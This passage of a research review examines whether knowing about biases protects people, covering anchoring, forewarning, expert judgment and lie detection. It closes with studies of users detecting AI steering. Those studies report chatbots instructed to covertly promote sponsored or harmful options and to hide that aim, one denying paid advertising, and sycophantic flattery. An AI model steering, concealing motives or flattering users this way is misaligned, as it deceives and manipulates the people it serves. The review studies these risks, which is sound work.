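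Wood and Quinn attribute the resistance to defensiveness. When people expect an attack on a view that matters to them, they think of arguments for their own side and against the other. The warning's effect did not vary significantly with the strength of the arguments in the message, so forewarning seems to reduce the influence of good arguments as well as bad ones.

A warning can also move people towards a message before they receive it. In 20 studies that measured attitudes between the warning and the message, the average shift towards the expected message was 0.37 standard deviations. The shift was larger when the warning mentioned an intent to persuade (0.42) than when it gave only the topic and the position (0.22). It occurred mainly on topics that mattered less to people. Wood and Quinn suggest that people were protecting their self-image, since someone who already partly agrees has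 less reason to feel gullible later. The shift was superficial, and in some experiments attitudes returned to their original position after the researchers cancelled the message.

All of these messages opposed the participants' existing opinions. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often have no opinion to defend, so the same kind of warning would probably protect them less.

### Direction and size

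The warnings about anchoring failed. Students adjusted their estimates in whichever direction the researchers suggested, but they could not tell how far to adjust. Those who received the warning after answering lowered their average estimate from 745, but not by nearly enough. The researchers wrongly told one group that large numbers make people's estimates too low. This group gave an average of 641, while three groups that learned the true direction of the effect before comparing the ID number with the number of doctors averaged between 487 and 539.

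When people overestimate a bias, they correct too much. For instance, reading words about kindness usually makes people judge the next person as kinder. In an experiment by Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), people who were reminded of the words just before the judgment overcorrected.

Duane Wegener and Richard Petty explain both kinds of error with their flexible correction model. According to the model, people correct for the bias they think they have, using their own beliefs about its direction and size. If those beliefs are wrong, the correction will be too, and it can create a bias where there was none.

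Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, tested whether people can correct for their feelings about a speaker. Students at Ohio State University read a case for compulsory final-year exams by a speaker who had previously worked at the rival University of Michigan. In an interview beforehand, the speaker either praised Ohio State students over Michigan's or did the reverse. Just before giving their opinions, some students read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. In the first experiment, with 120 students, those not given the instruction tended to support the proposal more when the speaker was likeable, and the instruction removed this difference.

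The second experiment, with 56 students, showed that the same instruction can create a bias. Some of the students had good reason to read carefully, because the exams might begin the following year. Without the instruction, these students supported the proposal about equally whichever speaker they had read, so there was no bias to remove. With the instruction, they corrected anyway, and the disliked speaker became the more persuasive one. Each condition had only about seven students, but the result matches the model's prediction. Someone who hears that a chatbot is biased and discounts everything it writes could make the same mistake.

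The experiment also provided some accidental evidence about motivation. Partway through, Michigan's football team beat previously undefeated Ohio State. Students who took part after the defeat reported making much less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and the instruction had no effect on them. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for very strong feelings, perhaps because the feelings seem justified.

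### Control over the response

People who know the correct answer do not always use it. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Lisa Fazio and colleagues, 2015) examines the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. Students first read a list of statements and rated how interesting they were. Some were false, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. The students then rated how true these statements and some new ones were, and finally took a test of the relevant facts. Repetition made false statements seem truer even to students who answered the corresponding test question correctly.

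Fazio and colleagues argue that a repeated statement is easier to process, and that people take this ease as a sign of truth, often without consulting what they know. Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2020) found that repetition did not increase people's belief in falsehoods that contradicted their knowledge if they judged whether the statements were true when they first read them. Repetition did increase belief when people first judged how interesting the statements were. Judging truth first did not help people who lacked the relevant knowledge.

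The students in the original experiments knew the facts, but nobody had told them about the effect of repetition. Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg (2017) found that warning people about this illusory truth effect reduced it without eliminating it. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, 95 people rated several options after receiving information in which some facts were repeated more often than others. Repetition shifted the ratings by 28 points on the study's measure when there was no warning, and by about 9 points when people were told that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests.

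In *G.I. Joe Phenomena*, Ariella Kristal and Laurie Santos (2021) offer a general account of why knowing about a bias so often fails to prevent it, a tendency Santos also describes in a video lecture, *Cognitive Biases*. The name comes from a children's cartoon that told viewers "knowing is half the battle". Kristal and Santos argue that some biases are "encapsulated", meaning that conscious knowledge cannot reach the process that produces them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. Other biases persist because people are not thinking of what they know when they act. A timely reminder can help with these, but not with an illusion like Müller-Lyer. Brashier and colleagues' results suggest that the illusory truth effect depends at least partly on attention.

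Forewarnings also depend on attention. In three of the experiments in Wood and Quinn's data, some people did a distracting task between the warning and the message. Without the distraction, warned people were 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations less persuaded than unwarned people. Warned people who had been distracted showed no such resistance. A warning at the start of a chatbot conversation may fail in the same way once the user is absorbed in a task.

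Specific instructions can help people where a general appeal to be fair does not. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked students with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research on whether it deters murder. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, but this made no difference, and those students still favoured the research that supported their side. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Both groups knew that bias was a danger, but only the second group had a method for dealing with it, and that method removed the bias.

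Training can teach such methods and let people practise them. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a video and a computer game that taught people about several biases, including anchoring, confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks) and the bias blind spot. The game also let players make decisions and showed them how biased those decisions had been. Immediately afterwards, the video had reduced each bias by at least 19%, and the game by at least 32%. Two months or more later, the reductions were still at least 19% for the video and 24% for the game. People also improved on kinds of problem the training had not covered.

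People tested soon after a course on bias may guess what the researchers are looking for. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge (2019) avoided this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Their 290 graduate students played a training game about confirmation bias either before or after working on a business case in another part of their course, depending on their timetables. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told the students it was related to the training. Those who played the game first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. This is good evidence that training can carry over to a decision without a reminder. But the students evaluated a fixed set of documents, and nobody chose new arguments in response to what they wrote.

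### When knowledge helps

The students with the ID number, the players who received empty praise and the readers of repeated statements all failed to correct for an influence they had already absorbed. They would have had to work out its effect on them and subtract it, but they could not tell from their own experience how large that effect was. Petty and colleagues' first experiment shows that this kind of correction can work, but their second suggests that its success was partly luck, because the same instruction also led people to correct for a bias they did not have.

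In most cases where knowledge helped, people could counter the bias without estimating its size. The students who had learned to spot fake stockbrokers could disregard them entirely, and people who considered the opposite result could apply the same standard to both studies. People warned that a persuasive message was coming could prepare objections before hearing it. In most of the successful cases, people also had an obvious cue, such as that warning, for when to use what they knew.

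A chatbot that steers users by choosing which true facts to mention gives no such cue, and even users who suspect it cannot correct for facts they have never seen. They could still adopt a routine that doesn't depend on noticing the influence, such as writing down their own view first or looking for the opposing case before every important decision. They would need to look for that case elsewhere, because a chatbot with a hidden goal could also choose which opposing arguments to show them.

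## Experts and biases in their own field

Professionals working in their own field have much more knowledge to draw on than students guessing how many doctors are in a phone book, and their expertise could protect them in several ways. Knowledge of the subject could help them recognise a wrong figure or a weak argument. Skill in persuasion or lie detection could help them see what another person is trying to do, and training about bias could help them notice errors in their own judgment. Professionals may have only some of these kinds of expertise. A judge may know sentencing law thoroughly without ever having read about anchoring, so an experiment with judges, like most of the older studies of professionals, mainly tests whether knowledge of the subject protects them.

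### Estate agents and judges

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, to value a house for sale. The agents toured the house and received a packet of information about it and nearby properties. The packets differed only in the list price, which ranged from $65,900 to $83,900. Agents who saw the lowest price valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at $75,190. The gap between these valuations was 41% of the gap between the list prices. For business students with no experience of property it was 48%, so the agents' knowledge gave them little protection. The students admitted that the list price had influenced them, but the agents denied it.

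The agents who said that the list price had not influenced them were wrong. Some influence may have been reasonable, since sellers usually know something about what their house is worth.

Studies have continued to support the effect of list prices. Filippova's *Higher CV Worth the Price* lists five later property experiments that also found anchoring. In *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a field experiment with agents and students, the agents' valuations moved by 67% of the difference between the anchors. Black's *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited* (1997) found that people familiar with property often set aside pricing information that was hard to process and based their expectations on the asking price.

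Experiments with judges used numbers that carried much less information. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by the same researchers, reports three experiments in which legal professionals received a demand from an irrelevant source, learned that the demand was random, or threw dice to set it. The demand influenced their sentences in all three, and experience did not reduce the effect. The dice were loaded to give a total of 3 or 9. According to a column on the New Zealand website interest.co.nz, those who rolled a 9 gave an average sentence of 8 months, and those who rolled a 3 gave 5 months.

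These were small experiments with invented cases, but Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) found a similar effect in a larger group of 167 American federal magistrate judges. The judges read a description of a serious injury and said how much compensation they would award. Those who first had to rule on a baseless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000 awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among the others. A later analysis of anchoring in legal decisions, quoted in Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, found somewhat weaker effects in criminal cases than in civil ones, and found that a counter-offer from the other side did little to reduce the effect of the first number.

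*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a mechanism of anchoring that helps explain why people deny that anchors influence them. Asking whether the average German car costs more than $100,000 brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind, while asking about $30,000 brings Volkswagens to mind. People then estimate the average carefully, but from a biased sample of cars. Similarly, a judge who considers a long sentence may think of more facts that would justify it. Because those facts are real and relevant, the decision later seems to the judge to rest entirely on the case.

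### Philosophers who knew about the effect

Judges and estate agents may never have heard of anchoring. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman studied people who often knew both the test problem and the bias being tested. They used the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, you can save them by flipping a switch that diverts the boxcar towards one person. In another, you have to push someone into its path. Most people accept flipping the switch but not pushing. But they judge flipping the switch more harshly if they consider pushing first.

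Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other people. The order also seemed to influence the philosophers' principles. The researchers asked about the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, and which would justify treating the two cases differently. According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the pushing case first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel thinks the order influenced some philosophers' judgments of the cases, and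 they then chose a principle to fit those judgments.

A larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. Besides the trolley cases, it used a famous test of framing, which is the effect of describing the same facts in different words. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. When the description gave the number of people who would die, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it gave the number who would be saved. The figures for the other graduates were 83% and 43%.

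Of the philosophers, 62% said they already knew about framing effects, and 13% claimed expertise in them. Neither group was noticeably less affected. The 40% who said they had held stable views on the trolley problem before the study were no less influenced by the order of the cases. The researchers also told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long to answer, but order and framing affected them no less.

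The comparison between philosophers and other academics was large enough to detect even a small difference. The comparisons among philosophers were less precise, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for experts. The earlier result about principles did not replicate. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect at similar rates whichever case they saw first (59% and 62%).

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also discuss David Mandel's objection that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If so, it would be rational to respond differently to the two wordings. But this does not explain why the same wording had a weaker effect when it came second, after a similar problem with the opposite framing. Experts in framing would presumably also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

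A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. Across all five, the philosophers were somewhat less affected, but the difference was not statistically significant. A problem like the disease case still swayed them. In another scenario, changing a question from saving five swimmers to killing a fisherman significantly affected only the laypeople, though this result would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The study also found no tendency among philosophers to judge their own actions differently from other people's, a bias that an earlier study had reported. Some reported expert biases are therefore probably false alarms, but the bias in the disease problem is not one of them. Valerie Reyna and colleagues (2014), whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite, found that intelligence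 analysts were more prone to this kind of framing than college students.

These philosophers knew about the bias, but few would have practised avoiding it and then seen their own errors, as players of Morewedge and colleagues' training game did. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest training with feedback as a more promising approach.

### Doctors and drug companies

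Doctors regularly meet professional persuaders, because drug companies send sales representatives to hospitals and clinics. In *Of principles and pens* (2001), Michael Steinman, Michael Shlipak and Stephen McPhee surveyed 105 of the 117 junior doctors in the first two years of a hospital training programme in San Francisco. Most considered seven of nine types of promotion appropriate. While 61% said that promotions did not influence their own prescribing, only 16% said the same of other doctors. Yet about two-thirds approved of rules on contact with representatives, according to the consumer group Public Citizen (2001).

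This is an example of the bias blind spot. Prescribing records are better evidence than a survey of whether doctors judge their own bias correctly. James Orlowski and Leon Wateska (1992) examined a hospital's use of two drugs before and after the manufacturers paid for some of its doctors to visit resorts. Use of one drug more than tripled and use of the other more than doubled, although most of the doctors had expected the trips to make no difference. The study did not assign doctors to the trips at random, and the talks there may have included some good reasons to prescribe the drugs, but the changes did not match national trends.

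The doctors knew a great deal about medicine and almost certainly noticed that a drug company was paying for the holiday, but they apparently misjudged its effect on them. Users who are told that a chatbot has a sponsor could similarly recognize an attempt to influence them but misjudge its effect.

### Professional lie detection

Police officers, judges and auditors often have to decide whether someone is deceiving them, which might give them a general skill at noticing hidden intentions. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people judged, without special equipment or training, whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.24, close to the 0.26 of the ordinary user in the invented example of chatbot steering.

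In 19 of the studies, people with relevant professional experience judged the same statements as people without it, and did no better. The non-professionals scored 0.025 standard deviations higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Across the whole literature, professionals believed 52% of statements and others believed 56%, which suggests that the job makes people more suspicious but no more accurate. But the difference in belief was not significant in the studies that compared the two groups directly.

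People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few reliable ones. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) and concluded that the shortage of reliable signs was the greater problem. They also found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence. A fluent chatbot doesn't give that impression, and if it influences users with true statements, even a perfect lie detector would not flag those statements.

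Some researchers think a few people detect lies much better than average. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports findings by Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman that a few psychotherapists are very good at spotting lies about feelings, and some police officers at lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree, because short tests produce some high scores by luck. When they corrected for this measurement error, they found that people barely differed in ability. Even if a few people do have this skill, it would be of little help to everyone else.

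Professionals can detect lies much better when they have evidence to check a story against. In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, Swedish police trainees interviewed people who might have stolen a wallet. Trainees who had learned to withhold the evidence until the suspect had given an account judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for those who had not. The method works because it makes liars contradict known facts, so interviewers don't have to rely on demeanour. A chatbot user could do something similar by asking about a subject they have already checked elsewhere, but they would have to know enough to notice what the answer left out.

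People may be less suspicious when they take part in a conversation. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined, people judged speakers they were talking with as more truthful than speakers they only watched. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to think of a conversation partner as a liar.

### When expertise does protect people

Some professionals develop very good judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it. The nurses could not explain at first how they knew, but interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Experienced fire commanders also often recognise what kind of fire they are facing and think of a workable plan without comparing alternatives.

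Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuition and Klein had spent much of his studying its successes, but together they argue that an expert's intuition becomes reliable only if the situation contains valid cues and the expert has practiced for a long time with rapid, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting largely meet these conditions, but picking stocks and predicting distant political events do not. An earlier review by James Shanteau, which they cite, found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

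A person may be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors, for example, may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and regard it as normal. A doctor's skill at diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that they can notice a slanted recommendation, even one about a diagnosis.

Knowledge of a subject can also protect people directly, even when they don't notice an influence. In the anchoring experiments by Wilson and colleagues, people who knew more about a subject were less influenced by irrelevant numbers. Estate agents were swayed despite their expertise, but they had to judge a house whose exact value nobody knew, and the anchors were all plausible. Experts may resist anchors that look wrong to them. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*,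 very precise prices, such as €978,781.63, influence amateurs more strongly than rounder ones but can backfire with experts. Earlier studies could not separate the effects of negotiating skill and knowledge of prices, because the experts bargained only over things they knew how to value.

Prior knowledge also makes attitudes harder to change. Wendy Wood (1982) found that people who could recall many facts and experiences relevant to their opinion changed it less after reading an opposing message. Wood, Carl Kallgren and Rebecca Preisler (1985) then varied the strength of the arguments and the length of the message. Well-informed people responded to the strength of the arguments, while poorly informed people were more persuaded by longer messages, even when the extra length added no better arguments. This is probably the best reason to expect experts to resist a chatbot that supplies many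 dubious facts. They may be less resistant to one that selects true facts, since a strong but one-sided argument may persuade informed readers too.

### Why people rarely get feedback on influence

To get good at noticing when others have influenced them, people would need the kind of feedback that fire commanders get. A judge would have to learn, soon after each sentence, how many months the prosecutor's demand had added. Nobody can tell the judge this, because nobody can observe what the judge would otherwise have decided. Judges therefore get almost no practice at checking whether something irrelevant affected a sentence, even after many years of sentencing.

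The results of a decision rarely show experts that they were influenced. A patient who recovers on a heavily advertised drug might have recovered just as well on a cheaper one, but the doctor sees only the recovery. The outcome can even reinforce the error. If a house's list price pulls both an agent's valuation and buyers' offers towards it, the eventual sale price will seem to confirm the valuation.

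The psychologist Robin Hogarth uses the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting the patients himself. Someone who always follows a chatbot's recommendations has a milder version of this problem, because they see how the recommended options turn out but never try the alternatives.

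People sometimes discover that they were lied to, but usually too late to learn from it. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people described how they had discovered a lie. These people rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They had typically taken days, weeks or months to discover the lie, and had relied on physical evidence or other people. People learn nothing from lies they never discover, and may go on thinking that they are good judges of honesty.

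Even clear feedback does not always reduce confidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein also write that experts can learn to notice when something in the outside world is unusual, but that even experts are not skilled at identifying the basis of their own judgments. By that reasoning, a professional who has seen enough corrected examples might learn to recognise an AI's tactics but still be poor at judging how those tactics affect their own thinking.

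Organisations can get some of the missing feedback by comparing groups. A court service could give judges the same case with randomly assigned sentencing demands, then show them how much the average sentences differed. A hospital could compare prescribing by doctors who do and don't see drug representatives, although the two groups might differ in other ways. Such results might convince professionals that a bias affects people like them.

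## Experiments on whether users notice AI steering

Researchers who write a chatbot's instructions know which option it was pushing, so they can ask users what they noticed and check the answers. They can also measure the steering's effect by comparing the choices of groups whose chatbots had different instructions. Across these experiments, the share of users who notice the steering ranges from almost none to a majority, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers asked.

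### A shopping assistant with sponsors

In early 2026, Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so without steering, people would have chosen one about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Everyone else chatted with an assistant built on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the assistant showed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In another, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third version added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to the persuasive assistant, and a fourth instructed the persuasive assistant to hide its aim.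 The choice of model made no significant difference.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy combines participants' answers to two questions. After choosing, they said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. Of the people who met the persuasive assistant without labels or concealment, 22.3% reported bias. They usually knew which books the assistant was pushing, since 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, compared with about 20% expected from random guessing. The average score was 17.9%, mainly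 because most people noticed nothing and so scored zero.

Every group saw some promotion, so the groups without active persuasion offer only a rough substitute for a false-alarm rate. Of the products that search users named, 24.4% were sponsored, compared with 37.6% for neutral-chat users. Dividing the detection scores by these figures implies that about 12% of search users and 10% of neutral-chat users reported bias. Many of them were probably guessing, because the search users did little better than chance at naming the sponsored books.

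With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a hit rate of 22.3% gives a d′ of about 0.5. This is roughly double the ordinary user's sensitivity in the invented example, but far below the roughly 2.5 needed for reliable detection. If half of all chats were persuasive, these users would classify about 56% of chats correctly.

### Concealing the steering and labelling it

Instructing the assistant to conceal its persuasion cut reports of bias from 22.3% to 14.6%, but it also made the assistant less persuasive. Compared with the neutral chat, ordinary persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 points and reports of bias by roughly 13 points. Concealed persuasion raised them by 14 points and roughly 5 points, respectively. On these rough figures, concealment reduced the influence and the reports of bias by about the same proportion, so it may have lowered the reports mainly by making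 the assistant less persuasive.

The transcripts support this interpretation. The assistant wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one when it had no instruction to conceal, and 29 more when it did. When instructed to conceal, it also linked sponsored books to the user's tastes less often and mostly stopped giving the other books perfunctory descriptions. Measured differences in tactics and style accounted for over 90% of the gap in persuasion between the two versions.

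Nearly all the persuasive assistants praised the sponsored books lavishly, but people's choices were more closely related to how the assistant treated the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant attached caveats to the others or said little about them. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the relationship may not be causal. If it is, users were paying attention to the praise when the treatment of the other books influenced them more. Praise is easy to notice, but a user can't tell that a book has received too little attention without knowing what a fair description would have included.

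With the warning and labels, detection accuracy rose to 35.1%, but 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than without them. This difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a true reduction of up to about 12 points. The comparison is also not strictly randomised, because the labelled and concealed versions ran two to three weeks after the others.

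Accuracy was surprisingly low given that the promoted books carried labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the assistant's arguments. Some may also have reported no bias because they didn't think of openly labelled promotion as bias.

### Noticing the steering and following it

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 528 people in the UK spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The assistant had instructions to favour one novel without lying. Participants then said which one they would want to buy, and about 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other. People who recognised that the assistant was steering them still often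 chose the promoted novel, a finding that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite.

Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants said the assistant had tried to influence them, and 96.3% of those named the right book. The steering still had a significant effect on participants who noticed it. It may have had a somewhat larger effect on those who did not, but the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.09).

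Several features of the experiment made the steering easier to notice than in the larger shopping study. There were only two books, and the assistant mentioned the favoured one about 15 times per conversation and the other about 9 times. The researchers paid a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering and told participants in advance that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books. No group had an unsteered assistant, so some of the 61% may have answered yes only because they distrusted the seller. Distrust alone can't explain how often they identified the favoured book, because guesses would have been right only half the time.

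The experiment is weaker evidence that noticing the steering fails to protect people. Werner and colleagues asked about the steering after participants had chosen, so some may have recognised it only when they read the question. The people who noticed were also not a random group, and their assistants may have steered more strongly, which could have made the steering both more obvious and more persuasive. A proper test would randomly assign some people to receive help in noticing, as studies of warnings do.

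The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues tested how people responded when they learned about the steering later. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive assistant, by 3.2 points in the neutral chat group, and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they seem to have learned something from the later explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

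Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant created genuine conviction, since most people who kept their book still wanted it. But about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost at least $2.99. Few people in any group seem to have cared much about their choice, which may be why it was so easy to shift. The researchers also picked the sponsored titles at random, and many would have suited the reader, so keeping one was not necessarily a mistake.

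### Recognising the product but not the motive

Users can notice what an AI recommends without realising why. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that put adverts in its ordinary answers. They recruited 179 Americans, who believed the study was about the chatbot's personality, and asked them to spend about 11 minutes using it to plan, write and ask whatever they liked. Some used a version without adverts, some used one with unlabelled adverts, and some used one that added a small "Sponsored" link to answers containing adverts.

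The advertised products came up nearly eight times in an average conversation. In the groups with adverts, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned the course providers Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. When the researchers asked directly about the "Sponsored" link, about half of the people who had received it said they hadn't noticed it.

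People who used a version of GPT-4o with unlabelled adverts rated it more credible and helpful than other participants rated GPT-4o without adverts. Tang and colleagues think the product links may have looked like references to reliable sources. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, find this concerning because the adverts made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks. With only about 30 people in each group, the difference in ratings is uncertain, but the ratings give no sign that unlabelled adverts put people off.

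Some people recognised the adverts immediately because other chatbots they had used did not behave that way. Adverts also stood out where they didn't belong, such as a plug for the design tool Canva in the middle of a cover letter. Asking about the chatbot's motives was unreliable, and one participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

People also had difficulty recognising an AI's hidden motives when it gave advice about money and personal problems. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o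 for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

Participants had either a neutral assistant, an assistant with the secret aim of promoting a harmful option, or an assistant with the same secret aim and a list of psychological tactics to use. In the purchasing decisions, participants switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). In the personal decisions, the rate was about 42% with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one.

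The researchers never asked whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but some participants suggested it did in their comments. For purchases, 13.2% did so when the assistant had only a secret aim, 28.9% when it also had the tactics, and none when it was neutral. For personal problems, the figures were 8.1%, 9.7% and 2.5%, and those differences were not significant. With about 40 people in each group, the highest figure represents about 11 people.

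The neutral assistant provides a comparison that the shopping studies lack, and hardly any participants wrongly suspected it of manipulation. But the comments probably understate how many people noticed the manipulative assistants, because some may have had suspicions they didn't think worth mentioning. Most participants also described the manipulative assistants as helpful (76% to 87%, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one).

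In the purchasing decisions, the list of tactics made the assistant's motives more noticeable but did not lead to more harmful choices. There, the assistant relied more on urgency, diversion and invented facts, which resemble a familiar sales pitch. In the personal conversations, nearly half of its replies tried to make the user feel good. Participants in Muir and colleagues' study had expected threats and pressure to be obvious and friendly persuasion to be subtle. These results suggest they were right, although the groups were small and the two settings differed in many other ways.

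### When the AI agrees with the user

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user, and it can change people's judgments even when the AI has no sponsor or secret instruction. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI over eight rounds of messages.

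People who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to do things like apologise. They also trusted it more and rated its answers 9% higher in quality, and some called it objective or fair. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026) found a similar pattern. Participants regarded chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as biased.

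This would follow if people assume that their own opinions are balanced and judge an AI by how far it departs from them. It makes perceived bias a poor guide to steering, because people will see an AI as neutral when it reinforces their mistaken opinions and as slanted when it corrects them.

Checking for false statements may not help either. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly treats sycophancy as biasing which evidence people see. In its experiment, participants tried to discover a rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary GPT chatbot behaved just like one instructed to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess. People who received random examples that fitted the rule discovered it nearly five times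 as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

Yet people can recognise sycophancy when asked to rate it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher than chatbots designed to be less sycophantic. This figure is comparable to a d′ and close to the 2.59 of the reliable user in the invented example. Ratings of uncritical agreement and fawning differed clearly between the chatbots, while ratings of excitement differed much less (0.46). The result is closer to an upper limit than to how well people recognise sycophancy in everyday use, because the chatbots were deliberately made different and people knew from the questionnaire what to look for.

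Some people notice sycophancy without being prompted by a questionnaire. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions by ChatGPT users who had noticed it, including some who worried that ChatGPT validated poor decisions. But people who never noticed would have had no reason to post, so these discussions can't show how common noticing is.

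### Arguing back

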